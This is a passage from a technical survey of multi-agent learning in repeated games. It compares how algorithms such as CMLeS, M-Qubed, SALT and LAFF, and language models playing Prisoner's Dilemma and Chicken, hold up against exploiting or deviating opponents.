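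Learning to respond to an opponent with a memory can take very long. If the opponent's behaviour depends on its own past actions too, the learner has to wait for rare histories to occur. With n players, M actions each, and an opponent that plays every action with probability at least λ, the bound can grow like

(1/λ)^(M^(nk)).

For two players with two actions each and λ = 0.1, this is 10,000 for a memory of one round and 10¹⁶ for a memory of two rounds. Tit-for-tat is much easier because it reacts only to the learner's actions, which the learner controls.

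CMLeS, which Doran Chakraborty and Peter Stone introduced in 2010, has similar guarantees. It converges to a Nash equilibrium in self-play, comes close to the best response against opponents with bounded memory, and earns nearly the security value against all other opponents. The designer only has to supply an upper limit on the opponent's memory. According to the *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, copies of CMLeS find a compatible joint strategy by repeated random sampling. In Chicken, the equilibrium they reach may pay a given player 1, 1.33 or 4, so that player's learner-side ratio may be 1, 0.75 or 0.25 respectively.

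### Compromise without knowing the other player's payoffs

All of these algorithms except CMLeS use the other player's payoffs, either to choose a commitment or to find an efficient joint plan. Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, study players who see each other's actions but not each other's payoffs. Suppose Row's own payoffs are these:

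| | Column: c | Column: d |
|---|---|---|
| Row: a | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Row: b | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Action a is dominant and guarantees Row 0.3. If the game is constant-sum, playing b is a mistake. But Column's payoffs may make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which settling on b and d gives Row 0.7 and Column 0.6, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for a and c. Row cannot tell from its own payoff table which game it is in, so it has to risk some losses to find out whether a compromise is possible.

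M-Qubed balances three tendencies. It uses reinforcement learning to estimate the future payoff of each action, given the players' recent actions, and favours actions with high estimates. It starts with optimistic estimates, so it keeps trying for good outcomes. When its attempts at compromise fail, it moves towards its maximin strategy, which it can compute from its own payoffs alone.

Crandall and Goodrich prove that M-Qubed's long-run average payoff is at least its security value in every game, against every opponent. In their self-play experiments, copies of M-Qubed approach the Nash bargaining solution in many two-player games. This solution maximises the product of the players' gains over their security values. In Chicken, it gives each player a payoff of 2.5, so M-Qubed's ratio is 0.4 if its copies reach it.

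They measure success by a "level of compromise", with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1:

(average payoff − v + 1) / (bargaining payoff − v + 1).

This resembles the learner-side ratio, but the added 1s compress the scale. A learner held to its security value in Chicken scores 0.73, and one that earns nothing still scores 0.55.

SALT, the algorithm in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, uses even less information, since it sees only its own payoffs. It builds on a satisficing rule in which the player repeats an action if the payoff meets its current aspiration, tries another if it doesn't, and slowly adjusts the aspiration towards the payoffs it receives. In Chicken, two players using this rule who start with high aspirations and lower them slowly usually settle on mutual yielding, which gives each a payoff of 2.

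Plain satisficing does not guarantee the learner its security value. Suppose the learner plays a version of matching pennies that pays it 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and it picks a side at random whenever it is dissatisfied. After a match it repeats its choice, so the opponent can always prevent a second match. After a mismatch it matches half the time. It therefore matches in only a third of rounds, although flipping a fair coin every round would guarantee one half. SALT modifies the rule to guarantee the security value. If copies of SALT settle on mutual yielding in Chicken, its ratio is 1/2.

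### Why safety invites bullying

A safe learner must earn at least 1 against an opponent who always dares, and it can do so only by yielding almost all the time. The opponent then earns 4. Powers and colleagues conclude that two safe algorithms can never form a learning equilibrium in Chicken. At least one player must earn 2.5 or less in self-play, and if that player deviates to always daring, its payoff rises by a factor of at least 1.6.

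DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022), in *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*, give up some safety to remove this incentive. They define a fair outcome as the one that maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over their security values, among outcomes the learner can enforce. To be enforceable, an outcome must give the opponent more over K rounds than a single deviation followed by K rounds of punishment. Their example is the Chicken game above with every payoff divided by four. The fair outcome there is to let a public coin toss decide who dares, which gives each player 2.5 on average in the units used here.

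An opponent with bounded memory is exploitative if the learner's best reply to it earns less than a chosen fairness threshold by at least a set margin, and the opponent would earn more than its fair payoff against the learner's maximin strategy. An algorithm is non-exploitable if no such opponent can average more than its fair payoff in the long run.

Their algorithm, LAFF ("Lead and Follow Fairly"), works through a fixed list of strategies in order of how much each might earn. It moves to the next one when its average falls short of the current target by more than an allowance for learning and chance:

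| Step | Strategy | Target in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learn a best response | 4 |
| 2 | Insist on the learner's best enforceable outcome | 4 |
| 3 | Learn a best response | 2.5 |
| 4 | Insist on the fair outcome | 2.5 |
| 5 | Learn a best response | 1 |
| 6 | Play the maximin strategy | none |

LAFF adds a test to the steps that could reward a bully. If the learner earns too little while learning a best response, or the opponent earns too much against the maximin strategy, LAFF tries to enforce the fair outcome instead.

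DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that LAFF is non-exploitable with high probability whenever an enforceable fair outcome exists. They also prove that its payoff per round approaches a benchmark for each of three kinds of opponent. The benchmark is the best-response payoff against an opponent with bounded memory who allows the learner its fair payoff, and the security value against an arbitrary adversary. For a "follower", who learns to best-respond to a consistent learner, the benchmark is the fair payoff if the follower insists on fairness and the learner's best enforceable payoff if the follower accepts anything. In a game of T rounds, the shortfall per round shrinks as T^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

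Each of these guarantees holds only against certain opponents. An opponent with bounded memory must use a fixed rule that gives every action a positive probability in every situation. The followers must have one of two extreme standards of fairness. The adversaries must not earn more than roughly their fair payoff against the maximin strategy, which excludes a Chicken player who always dares. The non-exploitability theorem covers only opponents with bounded memory, so it does not apply to a bully that keeps changing its strategy. Both players must also know the game.

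If the opponent dares in almost every round, LAFF ends up playing its half of the fair outcome, daring on heads and yielding on tails. The opponent then earns 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 2, which is less than the 2.5 it would get from the fair outcome. LAFF earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.5. Its learner-side ratio is therefore 0.2, half that of a safe algorithm with the same self-play payoff.

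### Regret that grows with the size of the deviation

The guarantees so far are the same for an opponent who deviates once and one who deviates in every round, unless both fall in a target class. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2024) gives a bound that depends on how far each player deviates from the algorithm. A player's total deviation, C, is the sum over all rounds of the absolute differences between the probabilities the algorithm prescribes for each action and those the player uses. If the algorithm prescribes one action with certainty and the player plays another with certainty, that round adds 2 to C.

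In zero-sum games, if every player follows the algorithm, the learner's total regret stays below a constant, however long the game lasts. If the players deviate, its regret is at most of the order of

√(1 + C_own + C_opponent) + C_own,

leaving out factors that depend on the number of actions. It also never exceeds the order of √T plus C_own. Suppose an opponent swaps its prescribed action in 100 of a million rounds, so that C_opponent is 200. The square root is about 14, while a worst-case bound would be about 1,000. Earlier algorithms could achieve constant regret in self-play by switching permanently to a cautious mode at the first sign of deviation, but then even a brief lapse left them with the worst-case bound.

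In constant-sum games, any no-regret learner already reaches a learner-side ratio of 1 in the long run, so the gain is in speed.

For games that are not zero-sum, Tsuchiya and colleagues prove a similar bound on swap regret, but low regret in these games does not imply a stable payoff. In Chicken, a brief deviation by the opponent could move play to the equilibrium where the learner yields and earns 1. The learner has no regret at that equilibrium, so the bound does not rule out this outcome, even when the deviation is small. Tsuchiya and colleagues argue that their bounds encourage players to follow the algorithm, because a player's regret grows in proportion to its own deviations but only with the square root of its opponent's. Outside zero-sum games, this incentive is weaker than it appears. For example, a Chicken player who always dares departs from the algorithm in every round, yet ends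 up with no regret and a payoff of 4.

*Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) gives an algorithm that guarantees each player constant regret in every finite game when all players use it. The algorithm resembles regret matching, but gives extra weight to actions that did well in the previous round. This helps in self-play, where strategies change gradually and the last round is a good guide to the next. Against a hostile opponent the last round may be a poor guide, so as a safeguard the learner computes a number that summarises its regrets and lowers its learning rate whenever that number crosses a threshold.

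They prove that the threshold is never crossed in self-play. The safeguard then has no effect at all, and play is identical round by round to play without it. With n players, at most d actions each, and payoffs between 0 and 1, the learner's total regret is at most

96√n × (2 + log d) in self-play, plus 21√(T × (2 + log d)) against arbitrary opponents.

With two players and two actions, the self-play bound is about 366. Over a million rounds, this is 0.0004 per round, while the bound against an arbitrary opponent is 0.035 per round. The learner has to observe the expected payoff of each of its actions, which is more than players usually see.

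Both algorithms do poorly against themselves in Chicken. They are deterministic rules for choosing mixed strategies, so two copies in a symmetric game always choose the same mixture. The only common mixture that leaves neither player with long-run regret is to yield a third of the time, which pays each 1.33. An opponent can still hold the learner to 1, so the ratio is 0.75. An opponent who always dares triples its own payoff.

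### Regret that counts the opponent's reaction

Liu and colleagues propose "repeated policy regret", the difference between the learner's payoff and what another strategy would have earned once the opponent had reacted to it. External and swap regret do not account for this reaction. By the new measure, two tit-for-tat players who cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma have done well, although their external regret grows in every round.

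The impossibility results show that the alternative strategy must not change too quickly from round to round, and that neither it nor the opponent may remember the past perfectly. Limiting memory to the last round is not enough, because a player can use its own actions to carry information from one round to the next.

The influence of old events must therefore fade exponentially. If two histories share their last L rounds, the probability of any action may differ between them by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), for a constant γ below 1. One of the efficient algorithms, which considers changing the strategy in only one round at a time, needs γ to be at most 1/8 in two-player games. This is so restrictive that it excludes even a noisy tit-for-tat, because an opponent who yields half the time after one history could yield at most about 56 per cent of the time after any other.

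A second algorithm allows stronger reactions. The opponent must have a bounded memory, always keep some minimum probability on every action, and change its strategy slowly. Tit-for-tat qualifies if it makes occasional mistakes. In Chicken, against a version that copies the learner's last action 90 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise, alternating earns

½ × (0.9 × 4) + ½ × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) = 2.35

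per round. The theorem promises the learner nearly this much, less a small cost because it too must keep some probability on every action. The number of rounds required grows like 1/ε⁴, so halving the permitted error takes about 16 times as long. None of this covers an opponent outside the class.

### The guarantees in Chicken

The table puts these results on one scale. The self-play payoffs for M-Qubed, SALT and LAFF assume that copies reach the compromises described above.

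| Algorithm | Self-play payoff | Payoff against constant daring | Learner-side ratio | Guarantee against a restricted opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers and Shoham | 2.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 2 against a coin-tosser |
| Powers and colleagues, bounded-memory version | 2.5 on average | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 against tit-for-tat |
| CMLeS | 1, 1.33 or 4 | 1 | 1, 0.75 or 0.25 | 2.5 against tit-for-tat |
| M-Qubed | 2.5 | 1 | 0.4 | none proved |
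| SALT | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | none proved |
| LAFF | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 against a fair-minded follower, 4 against one who accepts anything |
| Tsuchiya and colleagues; Soleymani and Piliouras | 1.33 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 against a coin-tosser |

Every algorithm except LAFF guarantees the security value and so reaches v/u exactly. Their ratios differ only because they earn different payoffs in self-play.

LAFF has the lowest ratio, but it may still be the best choice for someone who expects mostly payoff-seeking opponents. Suppose each opponent knows the learner's algorithm and can either accept the fair outcome or always dare. A payoff-seeking opponent dares against a safe algorithm, so the learner earns 1, but accepts the fair outcome against LAFF, so the learner earns 2.5. If a share q of opponents dare whatever the consequences, LAFF averages 2.5 − 2q, which is more than 1 when q is below three quarters.

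## Simulations, tournaments and experiments

A simulation measures what one deviator earns, but the rationality ratio depends on the best possible deviator, so a simulated ratio is only a lower bound on the true one. The lowest payoff a learner receives in a set of tests is an upper bound on its guaranteed payoff. Simulations are more useful for showing how much deviators gain in ordinary games, and how quickly.

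### Deviating from fictitious play and regret matching

Bajaj and colleagues averaged each of their results over 50 runs. Besides the three-action game of Vundurthy and colleagues, where the ratio was 1.7, they ran six games from the generator GAMUT, including the three mentioned earlier. In each of the six, the deviator faced both the ordinary algorithm and the version that adds a threat of punishment:

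| Algorithm and game | Self-play payoff | Deviator, no threat | Ratio | Deviator, with threat | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play, 1 | 25.3 | 99.3 | 3.92 | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| Fictitious play, 2 | 34 | 42 | 1.24 | 27.5 | 0.81 |
| Fictitious play, 3 | 66 | 72 | 1.09 | 41.4 | 0.63 |
| Regret matching, 1 | 54.9 | 72 | 1.31 | 18.2 | 0.33 |
| Regret matching, 2 | 60.1 | 98.5 | 1.64 | 22.2 | 0.37 |
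| Regret matching, 3 | 79 | 97.8 | 1.24 | 31.5 | 0.40 |

Without the threat, deviating raised the payoff by between 9 and 64 per cent in five games and almost quadrupled it in the sixth. With the threat, the deviator lost in every game, as the theorem for Rational-A predicts. Six games are too few to say how large the gain typically is. The table has no learner-side ratios because Bajaj and colleagues report only the deviator's payoffs.

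Both ratios can be worked out for another of their games, in which Row uses regret matching and Column deviates:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 6, 10 | 10, 7 | 7, 2 |
| Down | 5, 30 | 15, 15 | 8, 12 |

Left is Column's dominant action and Up is Row's best reply to it, so self-play gives Row 6 and Column 10. In the simulations, Column earned 14.9 by always playing Middle and 17.3 by mixing in Left 15 per cent of the time. Neither commitment is the best one. Row keeps choosing Down as long as Left makes up less than five sixths of Column's play, and just below that limit Column earns almost 27.5. The table combines the two simulated payoffs for Column with values calculated by hand:

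| Column's commitment | Column's payoff | Rationality ratio | Row's payoff | Row's payoff ÷ self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Middle | 14.9 | 1.49 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Left 15%, Middle 85% | 17.3 | 1.73 | 13.5 | 2.25 |
| Left 83%, Middle 17% | 27.5 | 2.75 | 6.67 | 1.11 |

The last row of the table is Column's Stackelberg value. Row has only two actions, so Column cannot average more than this against a no-regret learner. The true ratio for the game is therefore 2.75, and the better of the two simulated deviations achieved less than half of the possible gain. Row does well under all three commitments and can guarantee itself 6 by always playing Up, so its learner-side ratio is 1.

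In the journal version, Bajaj and colleagues tested a smoothed form of fictitious play on a game like their counterexample for regret matching. The deviator earned more than in self-play, even though its strategy was designed against ordinary fictitious play and may not be the best one against the smoothed form.

### Tournaments between algorithms

Most early experiments were tournaments. In a round-robin tournament, every algorithm plays every other, often including a copy of itself, and the algorithm with the highest average payoff wins. Crandall and Goodrich entered M-Qubed in tournaments of 17 learning algorithms across a variety of two-player games, where it performed very well. Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown ran a larger comparison, in which plain Q-learning outperformed many newer and more complicated algorithms. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the payoffs it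 has brought, without accounting for the other player's learning.

Yet Crandall and Goodrich list Q-learning, along with fictitious play, among the algorithms that do not guarantee their user the security value. The two findings are compatible because a tournament score is an average over the opponents that entered, while a guarantee must hold against every possible opponent.

The choice of entrants can decide the winner without changing any strategy's rationality ratio or learner-side ratio. Suppose always cooperate, grim trigger and always defect play the running Prisoner's Dilemma, each against all three strategies including its own copy. Grim trigger averages (3 + 3 + 1)/3 = 2.33 and always defect averages (5 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2.33, so they tie for first place. Always defect wins by 3 to 2.5 if a second always-cooperate player enters, and grim trigger wins by 2.5 to 2 if a second grim-trigger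 player enters instead.

An evolutionary tournament, in which algorithms that earn more become more common, is closer to a test of the rationality ratio. In a population that consists almost entirely of algorithm A, a newcomer B earns about U(B, A) while the others earn about U(A, A), so B spreads if deviating to it is profitable. If A resists all its rivals, its rationality ratio is at most 1 for those deviations. The learner-side ratio can still be low, because an opponent that harms both A and itself would soon die out and barely affect the result.

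In *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, Crandall (2014) later proposed a different measure, "disappointment", which compares a learner with the best strategy on a fixed list and resembles the repeated policy regret of Liu and colleagues. If both players run algorithm A, disappointment is the most a player could have gained by deviating to a strategy on the list. It is therefore similar to the rationality ratio, but is a difference between payoffs instead of a ratio.

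Crandall's first example is a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 0.6 each for mutual cooperation and 0.2 each for mutual defection, with 1 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Over 20 rounds against tit-for-tat, the two simplest strategies score as follows:

| | Average payoff | External regret | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0.24 | 0 | 0.36 |

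Crandall found the same pattern in some matches between learning algorithms. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, learners with lower regret tended to earn more against three of four opponents, but substantially less against the fourth. In Chicken, regret predicted payoffs even less well. The theory predicts this, because external regret does not account for how the opponent reacts. Crandall also notes that many algorithms need thousands of rounds to do well even in simple games, which limits the value of long-run guarantees in short interactions.

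### Learning tit-for-tat

Tournament entrants are rarely designed to defeat one particular rival. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, tested their algorithm, learning tit-for-tat, against an opponent designed to defeat it. A player using the algorithm trains one neural network by trial and error to maximise the sum of both players' rewards, and another to minimise the opponent's reward. After every episode of 20 rounds, the player tests whether a cooperative learner could plausibly have produced the opponent's actions. If not, it uses the second network for one episode.

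The exploiter runs the same test on its own behaviour. It cooperates when it expects to be caught and acts selfishly otherwise.

In Clifton and Riché's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Ratios of negative payoffs are misleading, so we add 3 to each payoff before calculating the ratios below, which makes the worst outcome 0. For each version of the test, the table shows the most profitable of the five deviations they tried, with payoffs averaged over 4,000 rounds and ten runs.

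| Learner's test | Self-play: learner, other | Deviation | Result: learner, deviator | Learner's ratio | Deviator's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | −1.28, −1.20 | Lenient test | −0.98, −1.38 | 1.17 | 0.90 |
| Medium | −1.13, −1.10 | Strict test | −1.44, −0.97 | 0.83 | 1.07 |
| Lenient | −1.11, −1.11 | Exploiter | −1.41, −0.98 | 0.84 | 1.07 |

The deviators' gains of 0.13 could be due to chance, since each average has a standard error of up to 0.1, but the learners' losses of about 0.3 are less likely to be. Against the medium test, the most profitable deviation was the same algorithm with a stricter test, rather than an exploiter. The stricter version probably punished more often than it was punished.

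The strict test made all five deviations unprofitable. An exploiter that wrongly assumed it was facing the lenient test earned only −1.81. But two players with strict tests earned less against each other than two with lenient tests, presumably because they punished innocent behaviour more often. Rational-A faces the same trade-off between missed deviations and false alarms.

Clifton and Riché then treat the choice of test as a game between two designers, one of whom may also send an exploiter. In equilibrium, that designer sends one 12 per cent of the time. The average payoffs are −1.23 and −1.08, well above the −2 from mutual defection.

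In longer runs, every version returned to mutual cooperation with every exploiter, and both players earned about −1 per round by the end. Both ratios are therefore 1 when computed from long-run payoffs, which don't reflect the loss over the first 4,000 rounds. An owner who needed the agent for only 4,000 rounds would still have suffered that loss.

Learning tit-for-tat did worse against a naive learner that pursued only its own reward. It punished the naive learner effectively but earned a low payoff itself. If such a match settles at mutual defection, learning tit-for-tat keeps half of its payoff from mutual cooperation, with both payoffs measured from −3.

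### Foolproof Cooperative Learning

Jacq, Perolat and colleagues also combine cooperation with limited punishment. In *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (2020), they present an algorithm for symmetric games, in which no player has a built-in advantage. The algorithm learns what each player earns from cooperating, from defecting and from being punished, and uses these values to set the length of the punishment:

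number of punishments = (defection payoff − cooperation payoff) / (cooperation payoff − punishment payoff), rounded up.

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, this ratio is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, which makes defecting no better than cooperating. In practice, Jacq and colleagues found that one extra punishment made the algorithm considerably more robust against selfish learners.

The tests of the algorithm used matrix games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, and four games on a grid where players move towards rewards. In each game, a selfish learner replaced one of the two players. It used either Q-learning or policy gradient, a method that makes actions more likely after they have led to high rewards. Over 20 runs, neither type of selfish learner ever did better in the end than a player who kept to the algorithm, so the measured rationality ratio is at most 1. In some games, selfish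 learners gained at first, before the punishments made defection unprofitable.

In rock-paper-scissors, the punishment had no effect because the punishment payoff equals the cooperation payoff. The formula then has a zero in the denominator, so the algorithm punishes forever by playing at random, and every player's average payoff is 0.

A three-player game shows the effect of the threat more clearly. Each player can share a cake, rob it or poison it. If all three share, each gets 1/3. A lone robber gets 1/2 if the others share, which would be a ratio of 1.5, but −1/2 if they both poison the cake. A Q-learning player facing two players with the cooperative algorithm learned to share and got 1/3, the same as in self-play.

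These tests are weaker than Clifton and Riché's, because neither selfish learner knew how the algorithm worked or tried to evade it. Jacq and colleagues prove that the algorithm is a learning equilibrium for symmetric games, which also covers cleverer deviators. But the proof assumes that players can tell each other when they are exploring, so that nobody mistakes an experiment for a defection.

### Language models with a different partner

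Researchers have recently run similar tests on language models. The models' parameters do not change during a game, but each model chooses its next action based on the history of play in its prompt.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) compared self-play with every mixed pairing of four open models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. These models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The models played a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the running example, except that a lone cooperator gets 0. Each match lasted 50 rounds, and each mixed pairing had ten runs.

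When asked for an action without any reasoning, the three larger models always cooperated with their own copies and with each other, so each earned 3 per round. Llama-3-8B almost always defected. When it played one of the larger models, the larger model began to defect too, and both earned about 1.

For a larger model, the learner-side ratio in that match is therefore about 1/3. Someone who replaced one of two larger models with Llama-3-8B would also cut their own payoff by two thirds. Grim trigger has the same two ratios against an opponent that always defects. But constant defection is easy to recognise, and the experiment did not include an opponent that defects only occasionally, so it does not show whether the larger models would tolerate one or retaliate.

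Two changes to the prompt had large effects. When Llama-3-70B reasoned step by step before answering, two copies defected and earned about 1 each. The security value is also 1, so the highest learner-side ratio a learner could guarantee rose from 1/3 to 1, but only because the self-play payoff had fallen. The second change replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", and play became erratic instead of cooperative. In six randomly generated dilemmas with these neutral labels, the three larger models cooperated in only 0 to 39 per cent of rounds.

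Fictitious play and regret matching depend only on payoffs and past actions, so renaming the actions does not change their ratios. A ratio measured for a language model may hold only for the wording of the game used in the test.

The same experiments included matching pennies, where the larger models mostly alternated between heads and tails. Their overall frequencies were close to the equilibrium's 50–50, but their next actions were easy to predict, as they are in fictitious play. Each round paid 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, and in some matches one player finished as many as 64 points ahead after 50 rounds.

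Other experiments give conflicting results on how cooperative newer models are. In *CoopEval* (2026), every model tested defected throughout in ordinary social dilemmas, regardless of its size or whether it was designed for reasoning. Models cooperated only when the researchers added mechanisms to support cooperation, and some mechanisms worked far better than others. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, models that defect throughout have the same perfect ratios and low self-play payoff as the always-defect strategy.

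*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) instead found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. It simulated populations in which agents had aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitudes and the more successful agents spread. The two studies used different prompts and procedures, so their disagreement may reflect the sensitivity to wording that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found.

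Several recent benchmarks test only self-play. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) told each of 13 models that the other players were running the same model, then had them play one-shot games without communicating. Two consistently earned more than the Nash equilibrium payoff in two-player games. A high self-play payoff is therefore possible without any history of play, but the result doesn't show how a model would do against a player that only pretends to be a copy. Such a player could easily exploit a model that cooperates because it believes it faces a copy.

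Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, had copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play five repeated games, with each game run 20 times for at least 200 rounds. The prompt described a cooperative plan, including how to punish a defection, and suggested that the other player was likely to follow it. Two simpler ways of prompting the model never produced the plan's actions in the final rounds. When a third method had the model guess the opponent's strategy and then compare the long-run consequences of its own options, play matched the plan in at least 99.5 per cent of the final rounds. This figure fell to between 73 and 79 per cent when the players had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations.

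Kang did not test a deviating partner, but the plan is simple enough to evaluate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator −5. A player who cooperates while the other defects is supposed to defect for three rounds and then cooperate again. Against an opponent that always defects, a player who follows this plan exactly averages −5/4 = −1.25. The opponent averages 1.25 instead of 3, so it has no incentive to defect constantly. Measured from the worst payoff, −5, the ratio to the self-play payoff is 0.47 for the learner and 0.78 for the deviator.

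A model that kept revising its guess about the opponent might do better by ceasing to cooperate. Under Kang's theorem, agents of this kind eventually come close to equilibrium play if each one gives some initial probability to the strategy its opponent is actually using. That condition fails when a deviator uses a strategy that the agent gave no initial probability.

A change of partner matters less when the players share a goal. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one Grok 3 Mini in teams with one to four copies of o4-mini. Teams of Grok 3 Mini alone scored 14.9 on average, and teams of o4-mini alone scored 11.3. The mixed teams scored between these averages, so Grok 3 Mini's score with o4-mini was at least 76 per cent of its score in self-play. Older reinforcement learners had done much worse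 with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves. The o4-mini players shared Grok 3 Mini's goal, so the result is little evidence of how it would score with a hostile or selfish partner.

### People and pricing software

Some of the first experiments with language models used opponents that defected at fixed rates. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against such opponents, and all three cooperated at least as much as a typical human player. GPT-4 behaved like grim trigger, which does not recover from a partner's mistake. It defected permanently after a single defection, even if the other player went back to cooperating.

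Human partners make such mistakes and bring their own expectations about fairness and turn-taking. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Akata and colleagues had models including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2 play two-action games against each other and against people. The models did well in games that reward self-interest and less well in games where the players have to coordinate. This suggests that a human partner can lower a model's payoff just by expecting a different convention, without exploiting the model.

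Kang cites research by Calvano and colleagues showing that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. In their simulations, a price cut by one algorithm led to a temporary price war, after which prices gradually rose again. The algorithms had therefore learned a limited punishment that nobody had programmed, similar to the ones that Jacq and colleagues build in.

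Kang also cites a study by Assad and colleagues that linked German petrol stations' adoption of pricing algorithms to higher margins in concentrated markets. Higher margins are consistent with learned punishment, but researchers cannot calculate either ratio from them. To measure the rationality ratio, researchers would need to know what a station could have earned by switching to different software while its rivals kept theirs.
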